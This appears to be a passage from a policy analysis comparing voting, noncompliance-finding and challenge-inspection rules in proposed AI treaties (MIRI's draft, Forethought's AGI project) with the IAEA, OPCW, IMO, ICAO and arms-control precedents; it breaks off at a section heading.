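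MIRI describes the council as a possible "neutral arbitrator", and it might be one in a dispute between India and Brazil. But when the United States or China is accused, the council consists of the accused and its main rival. Consensus minus one would make this worse, because either power could then find the other in violation by its vote alone. The council needs at least three members for the accused to stand aside and leave more than one judge. The draft allows the council to grow, but if it kept its consensus rule, every new member would also have a veto.

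Scher and colleagues defend the arrangement on the grounds that it reflects who has power over AI. They argue that no agreement is viable without both the United States and China, and that powerful states will join only if it suits their security and economic interests. They also want rule changes to require the agreement of only a few parties, because AI moves quickly. Their argument suggests that either country would refuse to join without a veto, though they do not quite say so.

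A better defence of the draft's consensus rule is that a veto protects the status quo, which for training is a ban. Neither country can raise the limits alone. Any run above 10²² FLOP needs written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors, so each country can block the other's larger projects. The same rule is lenient about cheating, however, because the council cannot find a violation without agreement. That would change under a reversed voting rule, in which a penalty takes effect unless members vote to stop it.

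If a finding were blocked, the rival could still act, because each of the two powers would run its own verification effort and Article XII lets a party act on credible evidence without waiting for the council. That party could begin with sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or bomb the facilities. The draft relies much more on deterrence between two superpowers than on judgment by a treaty body. This may be realistic, but a state that struck a data centre without a finding would be asking the rest of the world to trust its intelligence service, which is a weak position when the target denies everything.

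Consensus between two members also carries the risk that they agree too easily. The council can amend the treaty as soon as both members consent, and the other parties can only make recommendations. If the United States and China both wanted larger training runs, they could raise the limits for everyone, even if a hundred other parties objected.

### Forethought's 52 per cent

Forethought's joint project uses weighted voting and tries to limit the United States without frightening it away. The project would build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), votes follow equity, the members' ownership shares in the project:

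- The United States gets 52 per cent.
- The eight other founding members get 15 per cent between them. They are Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany.
- States in good standing, which include non-members that obey the limits on training, get 10 per cent.
- Later members can buy the remaining 23 per cent. Companies may buy equity too, but they get no votes.

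Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States can take them alone. Major decisions need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of at least six of the nine founders. Such decisions include releasing a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), amending the treaty and enforcing its rules.

The United States cannot take a major decision alone. It is almost 15 percentage points short of the two-thirds of the vote required, and it also needs the support of five other founders. The votes of all eight other founders would bring its total to 67 per cent, just enough to pass. Any four of them could block a decision, however little equity they held. These rules limit American power, as Forethought intended.

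The American power to block has no similar check. All the other voters together would have 48 per cent, too little even for a simple majority, so they could not find the United States in breach or punish it under the project's own rules. Forethought's reason for the American majority is that the United States dominates AI, and the most likely alternative to such a project is one that the United States controls entirely.

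The check on major decisions may also be weaker than it looks. The draft treaty text in Forethought's appendix omits the condition about founders and requires only the two-thirds vote. The result then depends on whether non-voting equity counts towards the total. If it does not, and companies bought the whole 23 per cent, the United States would hold 52 of the 77 voting points. That is 67.5 per cent, slightly more than two thirds, so it could take every major decision alone.

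| Type of decision | Can the United States pass it alone? | Can it block it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Yes, with 52% | Yes |
| Major, with the founders' condition | No | Yes |
| Major, in the treaty text, counting all equity | No, it has 52% and needs 66.7% | Yes |
| Major, in the treaty text, counting only votes, if companies hold 23% | Yes, with 67.5% | Yes |

Once all the equity is sold, this could happen only if companies had bought at least 22 of the 23 points. But the United States could also amend the treaty by itself from the first day, because unsold equity carries no votes either. Until other states had bought more than one point, it could write in whatever it liked.

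Forethought could close this gap by putting the founders' condition into the treaty text. It could also require two thirds of all equity, whether or not it carries a vote. But company shares would then count as permanent votes against. If companies held the full 23 per cent, any group of states with more than 10.3 per cent could block a major decision, and the project might struggle to decide anything.

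Removing the American veto is harder. Under a two-thirds quota, the United States would have to accept a third of the votes instead of 52 per cent. A smaller change would take away its vote only when it was accused. The others would then need 32 of the remaining 48 percentage points to act against it, while the United States kept its majority on everything else. Washington might still refuse, but it would be giving up much less than control of the project.

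Forethought took its model from Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global satellite telephone network. The United States began in 1964 with 60.1 per cent of the votes and a guarantee that its share would never fall below 50.5 per cent, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). For fourteen kinds of important decision, it needed another 12.5 per cent, which meant some European support. For some of these, including budgets and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 per cent after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5 per cent between them, so if all three sided with the United States, the Europeans could delay such a decision but not block it.

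Permanent agreements in 1973 capped the American share at 40 per cent. That was still enough to block a two-thirds vote, but the new board could also pass a proposal if all but three governors supported it, whatever their voting shares. The United States therefore needed at least three other governors to block a decision. A clause like this would suit an AI treaty because it would leave a leading power with a large say on ordinary matters but no veto when it stood nearly alone. However, the United States accepted the weaker terms for satellites after nine years of control, and a government might want control of AGI only for the first nine years.

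### Pressure on the voters

Even a voting rule without vetoes works only if members feel free to vote as they wish. A recent test is the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, whose members can adopt new pollution rules for ships by a two-thirds vote, with no vetoes. In April 2025 they approved a draft Net-Zero Framework, with a standard for cleaner fuel and a charge on emissions. The vote was 63 to 16, according to S&P Global, or about four fifths of the votes cast. They planned to adopt the framework formally in October.

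On 10 October the US State Department threatened to retaliate against countries that voted for the framework, according to Columbia Law School's *State Department Blocks Global Carbon Tax from International Maritime Organization*. Shakil and Baertlein (2025) reported that the measures under consideration included closing American ports to ships flying those countries' flags, restricting visas and imposing sanctions on officials. Nine diplomats said that the Americans used their most forceful language on smaller or weaker states, according to The San Juan Daily Star. The State Department called the accusations of bullying false, and a White House spokeswoman said that it was the IMO that had put pressure on countries.

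The framework never came to a vote that month because Saudi Arabia moved to adjourn for a year, and the motion passed by 57 votes to 49, with 21 abstentions (Ship Technology, 2025). The motion needed only a simple majority, and a government under pressure can more easily vote to delay a measure than to reject it. The IMO (2025) said that its members would use the year to work towards consensus.

Bloomberg's *How Trump Pressured Nations to Delay a Carbon Tax on Shipping* (2025) attributes the outcome only partly to the months-long American campaign, and oil exporters had their own reasons to oppose the charge. The two votes were also on different questions, so the fall from 63 supporters to 49 does not measure how many states changed their minds out of fear. But the threats clearly alarmed people. In November President Lula of Brazil, who was about to host the UN climate talks, urged governments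 to reject such "pressure and threats", according to AFP's *UN regulator says shipping still wants to decarbonize* (2025).

The majority still lacked confidence after the year's delay. *IMO Net-Zero Framework Holds Ground After Latest Round of Climate Talks* (Schuler, 2026) reported that the framework survived talks in early September 2026 largely intact, despite another American push to weaken it. When the members met again in London at the end of November, most still backed it, including the European Union, China, Brazil and the small island states. Yet they approved a weaker outline as the basis for further talks, as Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) reported. One option in the outline would let shipping companies that missed their targets invest in green projects and earn a return, whereas the earlier framework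 would have made them pay into a fund.

The IMO also called off the session that was to vote on adoption. The Maritime Executive's *IMO Defers Decarbonization Adoption With More Discussions Set for 2027* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that an American official had again threatened sanctions, this time on the ships and cargo of states that supported the plan. The IMO's secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, gave a different reason for avoiding a vote, saying that forcing a decision at the expense of unity could make the rules harder to put into practice later (Gao, *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*, 2026). His concern is reasonable, since governments have to carry out a fuel standard. But a body that avoids votes to preserve unity can end up deciding by consensus even though its rules allow majority voting, which gives the strongest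 objector a veto that isn't in the treaty.

Small states in an AI treaty would probably face worse threats. A government that would threaten them over a fuel charge would likely do so again over a finding that it had secretly trained a forbidden model, and it could threaten to cut off their access to chips and AI services as well as to its ports. China could do much the same to states that depend on its trade.

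A secret ballot would make it harder to punish states for how they vote, but it would also hide those votes from their own citizens. Drafters could also give the decision to a smaller council of states that are better able to withstand pressure, though small countries would then have less say. Neither change would protect states that have to enforce the decision afterwards, because they cannot impose sanctions in secret.

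If the United States or China stays out of the treaty, it has no vote, but the members' decisions do not bind it. The voting rule then affects only how quickly and firmly the members can agree to use their leverage, such as control over chipmaking machines and access to their markets.

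## Letting a majority find a member in breach: the IAEA and the OPCW

Two existing bodies let a majority of governments formally decide that a member has broken a weapons treaty. No government can veto this decision, called a noncompliance finding. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) oversees the 1993 ban on chemical weapons. But both depend on the UN Security Council for strong penalties, and five states have a veto there.

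### How the IAEA decides

About 180 states belong to the IAEA, and 35 of them sit on its Board of Governors. The Board judges whether a state has kept its safeguards agreement, under which the state accounts for its nuclear material and lets inspectors check the accounts. Under Article VI of the IAEA's Statute, the outgoing Board fills some of the seats each year and a conference of all the member states fills the rest. The Board names the ten member states most advanced in nuclear technology. If any of eight world regions has no state among the ten, the Board adds the most advanced one from that region. In practice the Board names thirteen states this way, and the conference elects the other 22 for two-year terms, mostly by regional quotas.

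The governments that negotiated the Statute quarrelled over this arrangement. *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026), a history of the Board's membership, quotes Israel's complaint about "so tortuous a method" and an Indian delegate's warning that a Board run by industrial countries would produce "a colonial situation". The arrangement has also been hard to change. An enlargement of the Board that members adopted in 1999 has still not taken effect, because two thirds of all members must first accept it. Even so, reserving seats for the most advanced members would suit an AI treaty. It would guarantee the United States and China a seat but no veto, and would adjust automatically if another country caught up.

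Each governor has one vote. The budget needs a two-thirds majority, but a noncompliance finding needs only a majority of those "present and voting", which excludes governors who abstain. At least 24 governors must attend. If 25 attended and six abstained, the board could find a state in breach by ten votes to nine.

Under Article XII.C of the Statute, inspectors report a suspected breach to the IAEA's director general, who passes the report to the Board. If the Board finds noncompliance, it calls on the state to remedy the breach "forthwith" and "shall report" it to all members, the Security Council and the UN General Assembly. If the state still does nothing, the Board can cut off the IAEA's technical help and ask for its equipment back. The conference can also suspend a persistent violator's membership rights by a two-thirds vote. These penalties would have little effect on a country with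 its own nuclear industry, and a leading AI power would need even less help from a treaty body.

Safeguards agreements under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) also let the Board report a state to the Security Council if it finds that the IAEA cannot verify that the state has kept its nuclear material out of weapons. The Board does not have to prove that a bomb programme exists. An AI treaty would benefit from a similar clause, since inspectors locked out of a data centre could rarely prove what was running inside it.

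### How the OPCW decides

The OPCW divides the work between an Executive Council of 41 members and a conference of all 193 parties. Under *Article VIII* of the Chemical Weapons Convention, regional groups choose the council's members for two-year terms. Western European and other states get ten seats, Africa and Asia nine each, Latin America and the Caribbean seven, and Eastern Europe five. The last seat alternates between Asia and Latin America and the Caribbean. As a rule, 16 seats go to the states with the largest chemical industries in their regions.

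The council decides matters of substance by two thirds of all its members, so it needs 28 votes. Abstaining or being absent therefore has the same effect as voting no, and any 14 members can block a decision by not voting yes. In the conference, the chairman must first put off the vote for 24 hours to look for consensus. After that, a proposal needs two thirds of only the members present and voting.

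Any party can demand a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspect site, though none has ever done so. When the council has concerns about a state, it can ask the state to fix the problem by a deadline. If the state misses the deadline, Article XII lets the conference suspend the state's rights on the council's recommendation. For breaches that could do serious damage, the conference can recommend collective measures such as sanctions, and it must take especially grave cases to the General Assembly and the Security Council. Article VIII protects every party's membership, so the conference cannot expel a violator, which remains bound by the ban and open to inspection.

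### The IAEA's findings since 1991

| State | Year of finding | What the Security Council did |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq | 1991 | Condemned Iraq, which was already under UN sanctions after the Gulf War |
| Romania | 1992 | Nothing. A new government had itself disclosed its predecessor's secret plutonium work |
| North Korea | 1993, again in 2003 | Urged it to comply in 1993 and took no action in 2003. Broad sanctions followed its first nuclear test in 2006 |
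| Libya | 2004 | Welcomed its decision to give up its weapons programme |
| Iran | 2005 | Demanded a halt to enrichment in July 2006 and imposed sanctions that December |
| Syria | 2011 | Nothing |
| Iran | 2025 | Met in October 2026 but imposed nothing new |

Only the 2005 finding against Iran led fairly directly to sanctions. Russia and China abstained on it, but in February 2006 both voted to report Iran to the Security Council, and the Board passed the resolution by 27 votes to three. In 2011 both opposed the finding against Syria, over a reactor that Israel had bombed four years earlier. The finding passed by 17 votes to six with 11 abstentions, and the Security Council did nothing. The Board can find a member in breach without Russia's and China's votes, but penalties have depended on their support.

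### Iran, from finding to referral

The 2025 finding arose from the IAEA's efforts since 2019 to get Iran to explain uranium particles found at several undeclared sites. Western officials suspect the particles came from a secret weapons programme that ran until 2003, while Iran says its programme has always been peaceful. In its resolution of 12 June 2025, the Board accused Iran of "sanitizing locations" and of repeatedly failing to give technically credible explanations (IAEA (2025)).

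The vote was 19 to three, with 11 abstentions. Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against, and Paraguay and Venezuela could not vote because they had not paid enough of their dues, according to AFP's *UN nuclear watchdog slams Iran's 'non-compliance'* (2025). Under Article XIX of the Statute, a member loses its vote once it owes two years' contributions.

Iran responded the same day by announcing a new enrichment plant. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, according to Reuters' *IAEA reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), and the United States joined in nine days later. The resolution did not call for force, and Israel must have planned the attack long before the vote. But the timing made it easy for Iran to argue that the Board had helped enable the attack. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA after the strikes. Inspectors had been due to visit the new plant,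 in Isfahan, on the day the bombing began, and they still do not know exactly where it is.

Although the Statute says that the Board "shall report" noncompliance, the Board took fifteen months to report Iran's. Britain, France, Germany and the United States, which had sponsored the finding, later explained the delay in the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026). They said the Board "deferred its statutory reporting obligation" in June 2025 to give Iran time to change course. The Board put off the report again that September, passed up another chance in November, and put it off once more in March 2026. Reporting was not automatic despite the word "shall", because the Board still had to vote on when to do it.

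In September 2025 Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on a way to resume inspections. On 20 November the IAEA's Board voted 19 to three, with 12 abstentions, to tell Iran to comply fully, and Iran formally cancelled the agreement in response. Davenport (2025) noted in *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* that Iran had already called the agreement void and had taken no steps to carry it out, so the vote may have reduced inspectors' access less than the cancellation suggests.

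The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, killing its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. On 10 June the Board ordered Iran to declare its remaining enriched uranium and let inspectors verify it. The vote was 21 to three with 10 abstentions, and Venezuela again could not take part, according to Dawn's *IAEA board passes resolution demanding Iran report uranium stocks* (2026). On 9 September the Board finally voted to report Iran to the Security Council, by 23 to three with eight abstentions. One member could not vote because of unpaid dues, according to diplomats cited in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.N. nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the U.N. Security Council*. Russia, China and Niger opposed both resolutions.

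Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, called the referral a "political tool" and said the war made safe access to the sites "materially impossible". A deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, complained that Iran's enemies attacked inspected facilities and then used the disruption as a pretext for a resolution. His complaint has some merit against the United States, which bombed the sites and then co-sponsored the resolutions about them, but less against the original finding, which the Board made before the bombing and based on particles that inspectors had been asking about for years. President Masoud Pezeshkian said later in September that Iran would accept verification as part of a wider diplomatic agreement, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026).

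Eight days after the referral, Russia and China vetoed an American proposal to extend the panel of experts that monitored UN sanctions on Iran. The sanctions had returned in 2025 by a separate procedure. Eleven of the Security Council's fifteen members supported the proposal (Massoud, *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring*, 2026). Russia argued that the Council had already closed the Iranian nuclear file (Anadolu, *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session*, 2026). When the Council met on 27 October to discuss the referral, Russia rejected the legality of that meeting too, according to the Iranian state outlet PressTV (*China slams US policy on Iran*, 2026). At the meeting, the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, asked Iran for access "without any further delay" (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*,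 2026).

Iran has not granted it. *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that in November Iran told the IAEA that talks on inspections could not proceed while President Trump was threatening more attacks. By the IAEA's count, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, a short step from the 90 per cent used in weapons. Grossi has said this could be enough for up to ten bombs. Inspectors should check such material every month, but they have not seen it since June 2025. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that in the latest quarter inspectors visited only the undamaged power plant at Bushehr.

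### Syria, from blame to suspension

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus, and handed over its declared stockpile for destruction. Chemical attacks continued, and the government and its opponents blamed each other. In 2015 the Security Council set up a joint UN-OPCW team to identify the attackers. The team blamed the government for several attacks, and in late 2017 Russia vetoed the renewal of the team's mandate.

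The following June, three months after a nerve-agent poisoning in the English city of Salisbury, Britain brought the matter to a special session of the OPCW's conference. The conference voted 82 to 24, over Russian opposition, to let the OPCW itself identify those responsible for attacks in Syria. The majority thus restored the work that the veto had ended, by moving it to a body where no state has a veto. This succeeded because the OPCW already existed and had a conference that could vote on the change. An AI treaty that gave one body the sole right to investigate would lack such an alternative.

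*States Censure Syria for Chemical Weapons Violations* (Quinn and Masterson, 2021) reports that in 2020 the new team concluded that the Syrian Air Force had carried out three attacks with sarin and chlorine in March 2017. That July the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare all its chemical weapons and clear up 19 gaps in its earlier declaration. The decision needed 28 votes and passed by 29 to three, with nine abstentions. Syria missed the deadline. On 21 April 2021 the conference suspended Syria's rights to vote, stand for election and hold office, by 87 votes to 15 with 34 abstentions. The OPCW had never before suspended a member's rights.

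DW called the suspension largely symbolic, and it did not persuade President Bashar al-Assad's government to admit anything. Rebels overthrew that government in December 2024, and the new authorities let OPCW teams in to look for undeclared weapons. The suspension did little to bring this about, but the OPCW's years of investigation had produced a list of unanswered questions that gave the teams somewhere to start.

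### How the count decides the result

A voting rule has to set what share must vote yes and whose votes count toward the total. Whose votes counted mattered more in all these cases, though drafters usually argue about the share.

| Vote | For, against, abstaining | Yes votes as a share of votes cast | Yes votes as a share of all members |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA Board on Syria, 2011 | 17–6–11 | 74% | 49% |
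| IAEA Board on Iran, June 2025 | 19–3–11 | 86% | 54% |
| IAEA Board on Iran, June 2026 | 21–3–10 | 88% | 60% |
| IAEA Board on Iran, September 2026 | 23–3–8 | 88% | 66% |
| OPCW council on Syria, 2020 | 29–3–9 | 91% | 71% |
| OPCW conference on Syria, 2021 | 87–15–34 | 85% | 45% |

All of the IAEA resolutions in the table would still have passed if the rule had been two thirds of the votes cast instead of a simple majority, but none would have passed if it had been two thirds of all 35 Board members, or 24 votes. The referral of September 2026 would have fallen one vote short, with one member unable to vote because of unpaid dues. Fewer than half the Board's members supported the 2011 finding against Syria.

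The OPCW's conference suspended Syria with 87 of the 102 votes cast. 136 states took part, and the proposal would have needed 91 votes if abstentions had counted. The United Nations' *Syria Must Declare All Chemical Warfare Agents Produced at Former Production Facility* reports that Viet Nam's delegate pointed out in the Security Council that the parties not "present and voting" outnumbered those in favour. Of the 193 parties, 91 were not present and voting, while 87 voted in favour.

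The difference would matter even more if an AI body accused a leading power. American pressure at the International Maritime Organization showed that a small state under threat may abstain rather than vote the way it wants. Suppose 14 members of a 35-member body vote to find the United States in breach, six vote against and 15 abstain for fear of retaliation. The finding passes with 70 per cent of the votes cast. If abstentions count towards the total, it gets only 40 per cent and fails, so the United States could block a finding just by frightening enough states into abstaining.

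If only votes cast are counted, the accused member can say that most members did not support the finding. A drafter could answer this by also requiring yes votes from, say, a third of all members. The attendance rule also needs care, because at the IAEA twelve absent governors would be enough to prevent the Board from deciding anything.

### Findings against great powers

No permanent member of the Security Council is on the IAEA's list, and none is ever likely to be, because the NPT exempts those five states from full inspection. Under voluntary agreements, they choose which civilian sites to open to inspectors and can withdraw a site later. The Board could hardly find China in breach for diverting uranium to weapons when the NPT lets China make them. Because of this exemption, the five have not needed a veto on the Board, so its record offers little evidence of how majority voting would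 work against a superpower.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has the same rules for everyone, which makes the OPCW a better test. The United States and Russia had declared the largest stockpiles, and both missed the final deadline of April 2012 for destroying them. Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in 2023. In December 2011, the conference voted 101 to one, with Iran opposed, to let the work continue under closer reporting. It made no noncompliance finding, although both governments admitted that they would be late. This was lenient but not obviously favouritism, since both were destroying their weapons under inspection and the same decision covered Libya.

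Accusations that Russia has used chemical weapons have met with more caution. After the Salisbury poisoning in 2018, the OPCW confirmed Britain's identification of the nerve agent but did not say where it came from. Russia proposed a joint investigation with Britain, but only six members of the Executive Council voted for it. In 2020 the OPCW found that the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny had been poisoned with an agent of the same Novichok family. Quinn and Masterson report that 58 states condemned the attack in a joint statement the following April. That October, 45 states put formal questions to Russia, which replied with questions of its own.

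The OPCW could go no further in Navalny's case because, under the 2018 decision, it may help to identify an attacker outside Syria only if the state where the attack happened asks for it, and Navalny fell ill over Russia. OPCW laboratories have found a riot-control gas, which the convention bans in warfare, in samples from the front line in Ukraine, but the OPCW has not named the side that used it. The other members did punish Russia in November 2023, when they voted it off the Executive Council by electing other East European states.

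The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) has gone further. In July 2014 a missile brought down Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine, killing all 298 people on board. International investigators traced the missile to a Russian army brigade, and in 2015 Russia vetoed a proposal for a UN tribunal. In March 2022 Australia and the Netherlands took the case to ICAO, whose council of 36 states can settle disputes under the 1944 Chicago Convention. A decision needs a majority of the whole council, and a party to the dispute may not vote. On 12 May 2025 the council found that Russia had breached its duty not to use weapons against a civil aircraft in flight. This was the council's first decision on the merits of a dispute between two states.

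The Kremlin rejected the decision as biased. Russia had walked out of the proceedings in 2024, but in September 2025 it appealed to the International Court of Justice. Under Article 86 of the Chicago Convention, an appeal suspends such a decision until the Court rules. Later that month Russia stood for election to ICAO's council, where it had lost its seat in 2022, and lost again.

The MH17 case shows that a majority can find against a state with a veto in the Security Council. It gives less reason to expect a finding against the United States or China, because Russia had few allies in 2025 and no seat on ICAO's council. When an American warship shot down Iran Air flight 655 in 1988, killing 290 people, Iran asked the same council to condemn the United States. The council deplored the accident but did not find the United States in breach. Iran then sued at the International Court of Justice,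 and the two governments settled in 1996, with the United States agreeing to pay the victims' families. The MH17 decision also came almost eleven years after the event. An AI body would have to move much faster, since a forbidden training run might last only a few months.

Israel, India and Pakistan never joined the NPT, so the IAEA's Board cannot rule on whether they were entitled to build nuclear weapons. If the United States or China stayed out of an AI treaty, the treaty's governing body could publish facts about their training runs but could not find them in breach.

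### The charge that voting politicises the body

States that lose these votes usually object that governments with grudges are deciding questions that should be left to experts. After Syria's suspension, Russia's ambassador to the UN, Vassily Nebenzia, said that the West was using the OPCW for "regime change". In September 2026 China, Russia and Iran said in a joint statement that reporting Iran "risks politicizing what should fundamentally remain a technical matter", according to the Arms Control Association.

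The best evidence for the charge is that the Board treated similar cases differently. In 2004 South Korea, an American ally, admitted that its scientists had secretly enriched a tiny amount of uranium, some of it to 77 per cent, and separated a little plutonium. The Board expressed serious concern but made no noncompliance finding. The small amounts and South Korea's cooperation were good reasons for leniency. But Romania's new government had also come forward about a similarly small experiment, and the Board reported Romania to the Security Council.

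Russia also attacked the evidence against Syria. It told the Security Council that OPCW investigators had never visited Saraqib, the site of a 2018 chlorine attack, and had relied on samples and witnesses from the White Helmets, a rescue group in rebel areas. The investigators answered that Syria had not given them the access and material they asked for. Some countries that were not Syria's allies were also uneasy. India told the Council that the report on Saraqib fell short of an impartial, evidence-based investigation, and Niger feared that suspending Syria would damage its cooperation with the OPCW.

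Supporters of the votes can reply that a consensus rule would be at least as political, because it would let the accused or a single ally decide the outcome. Russia, whose air force fought for Assad, was not a neutral judge of his conduct. In both cases, the body's own staff had done technical work before the vote. The OPCW's investigators had published their findings, on a stated standard of "reasonable grounds to believe", three months before the council acted. The IAEA's inspectors had been reporting on the particles in Iran for years. Russia and China also accepted the procedure they now call political when they voted in 2006 to report Iran to the Security Council.

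The reply is convincing about the facts of these cases but less so about how they were chosen. Nobody has offered a good technical explanation for Syria's sarin, but a majority of governments did choose which suspicions to pursue and how long to wait before reporting Iran. A treaty could reduce that choice by requiring the technical staff to publish their findings on every suspected breach, using the same standard of evidence, and requiring the members to vote by a fixed date. The members would still decide, but they would have to explain publicly any decision not to find a friendly state in breach.

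An AI body would be more open to the charge than the IAEA or the OPCW. Any competent laboratory can retest a sample of sarin or a uranium particle. A claim about a secret training run might rest on electricity use, chip records and a rival's intelligence reports, which others would find much harder to check.

### What a finding is worth without the Security Council

Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, a research organisation, called the 2026 referral of Iran "an exercise in futility", because Russia and China would block any action in the Security Council (Gulf News). He is right that they would block new UN sanctions, but a finding of breach can still affect what governments do outside the Council.

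One effect is that states protecting a violator have to defend themselves in public. Since 2022 the UN General Assembly has had to meet within ten working days of any Security Council veto. At the debate on 1 October 2026, China blamed the quarrel over the sanctions panel on America's withdrawal from the 2015 nuclear deal and its two rounds of strikes during negotiations, according to Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026). China did not appear embarrassed, and the Assembly cannot override a veto.

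A finding also gives governments an official decision to cite when they impose their own penalties. Vaez said some saw the referral as a way to add legal pressure to the economic pressure and naval blockade Iran already faced. A finding can also help a government justify force, as Iran complains, so an accused state may fear it even when the Security Council does nothing.

Inspectors can lose their access because of that fear. Iran has repeatedly answered resolutions by cooperating less, and it has threatened to leave the NPT. The bombing did much more than the votes to end inspections at the damaged sites, but an AI body should still expect a leading power to respond to a finding by cooperating less. If the United States closed its data centres to inspectors after a finding, the other parties would know less than before about what it was training. The clause on being unable to verify would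 help, since the closure itself would give those parties grounds to act.

For AI, a finding of breach would matter most to the few countries that supply chips and chipmaking machines. If the Dutch government stopped ASML from servicing its machines in the United States, it would infuriate an ally, and the company would probably sue. An official finding would help it justify the decision to both. But the Netherlands would face US retaliation largely alone unless the treaty obliged the other suppliers to act at the same time, and neither the IAEA's Statute nor the Chemical Weapons Convention imposes such a duty after a finding.

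## Inspecting every frontier developer on the same terms

Finding a state in breach requires evidence, and for AI much of it would have to come from inside the accused state's data centres. Inspection is symmetric when every party that hosts a frontier developer admits inspectors on the same grounds, at the same speed and with the same powers. The burden would still be uneven, because the United States has the most computing power and would probably receive the most inspections.

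### Three ways to inspect a powerful state

Rivals can inspect each other, as the United States and the Soviet Union did under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987. Both gave up ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Each could make 20 short-notice visits a year to the other's sites for the first three years, 15 for the next five and 10 for the last five. The Americans also stationed inspectors at the gate of a missile plant at Votkinsk in Russia, and the Soviets did the same at Magna in Utah. Scher and colleagues, whose draft for MIRI borrows from the treaty, note that these inspectors could weigh and sometimes x-ray vehicles leaving the plants but could not go inside. The START I treaty of 1991, which cut long-range nuclear arsenals, led to hundreds more inspections within a few years.

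Each government had a reason to treat the inspectors well, because it wanted the same treatment abroad. But the arrangement lasts only as long as both governments want it. The INF inspections ended on schedule in 2001. When the United States later accused Russia of testing a banned missile, inspectors had no right to check, and the United States left the treaty in 2019. Inspections under New START, the last treaty of this kind, stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia refused to resume them in 2022.

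The Chemical Weapons Convention assigns inspections to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), whose inspectors visit ordinary chemical plants in America and China under the same rules as plants in Belgium.

The five nuclear-weapon states chose the terms of their own inspection. During the talks on the NPT, West Germany and Japan complained that inspection would burden their nuclear industries and expose trade secrets, while their American competitors would be exempt. In December 1967 President Johnson offered to open American nuclear sites to inspection too, except those with "direct national security significance". The other four states later made their own offers. The IAEA inspects only a few of the sites offered, partly because it has little money. The offers responded to a complaint about fairness but hardly constrained the five states.

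Under a voluntary inspection system, a government could look generous by opening the data centres that serve chatbots to the public while keeping closed the one where its best developer trains new models. Some proposals would put a government's own evaluators inside its AI companies, but other states would have to take that government's word for what the evaluators found.

### Two procedures for a suspected site

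Routine inspections cover the sites that a state has declared. For the rest, a treaty needs challenge inspections. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a party can demand one at any facility in another member state, declared or not, as the Center for Nonproliferation Studies explains. The convention's ninth article, *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, and a detailed annex, *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, set out the procedure:

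1. Any party can send a request to the OPCW, naming the site and the rule it thinks the other state has broken. It needs nobody's support.
2. The Executive Council has 12 hours to stop the inspection. That takes three quarters of all its members, or 31 of 41, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. The members must also consider the request frivolous, abusive or outside the convention's scope.
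3. The accused state learns the location at least 12 hours before the inspectors land.
4. The inspectors reach the edge of the site within 36 hours of landing. If the state disputes where the edge is, the two sides can argue about it for another 72 hours.
5. The inspectors get inside no later than 108 hours after landing, and then have up to 84 hours to work.

A state can therefore get five days between the notice and the time inspectors first enter the site. Meanwhile, the inspectors photograph traffic leaving the site and can check lorries, but not people or private cars.

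Under Article X of the MIRI draft, a party brings "credible information about dangerous AI activities" to the council, and an inspection goes ahead only if the United States and China both agree. The draft sets no deadline for their decision. Once they call for an inspection, the accused state must open the site within 24 hours, and officials from other parties can search vehicles and people leaving it. The accuser and the accused must both approve the inspectors. No party has to accept more than 20 such inspections a year, unless the council agrees to change the limit.

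MIRI's procedure is faster once the council has agreed. Searching people also makes sense, because someone could carry a model out on a drive. But the two texts differ most in what happens when governments disagree. Under the convention, the United States would need 31 other governments to stop an inspection on its soil, whereas in MIRI's council it could stop one alone. Scher and colleagues say they modelled their challenge inspections on the convention's, but they left out the rule that takes the decision away from the accused government.

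Another version of the draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, comes closer to inspecting every developer on the same terms. Published on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, it would let a 15-member council order a challenge inspection by simple majority. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would have seats on the council but no veto.

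The convention's reversed vote, under which an inspection goes ahead unless the council votes to stop it, would work even in a council of two. If China asked to inspect a site in Texas and neither China nor the United States could vote, nobody could block the inspection. Each power could harass the other with requests, but the cap of 20 a year already limits this. MIRI could therefore remove the veto over inspections without adding members to its council. The United States and China might refuse to sign, but both accepted much the same risk for their chemical plants in 1997.

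### Why nobody has used the right

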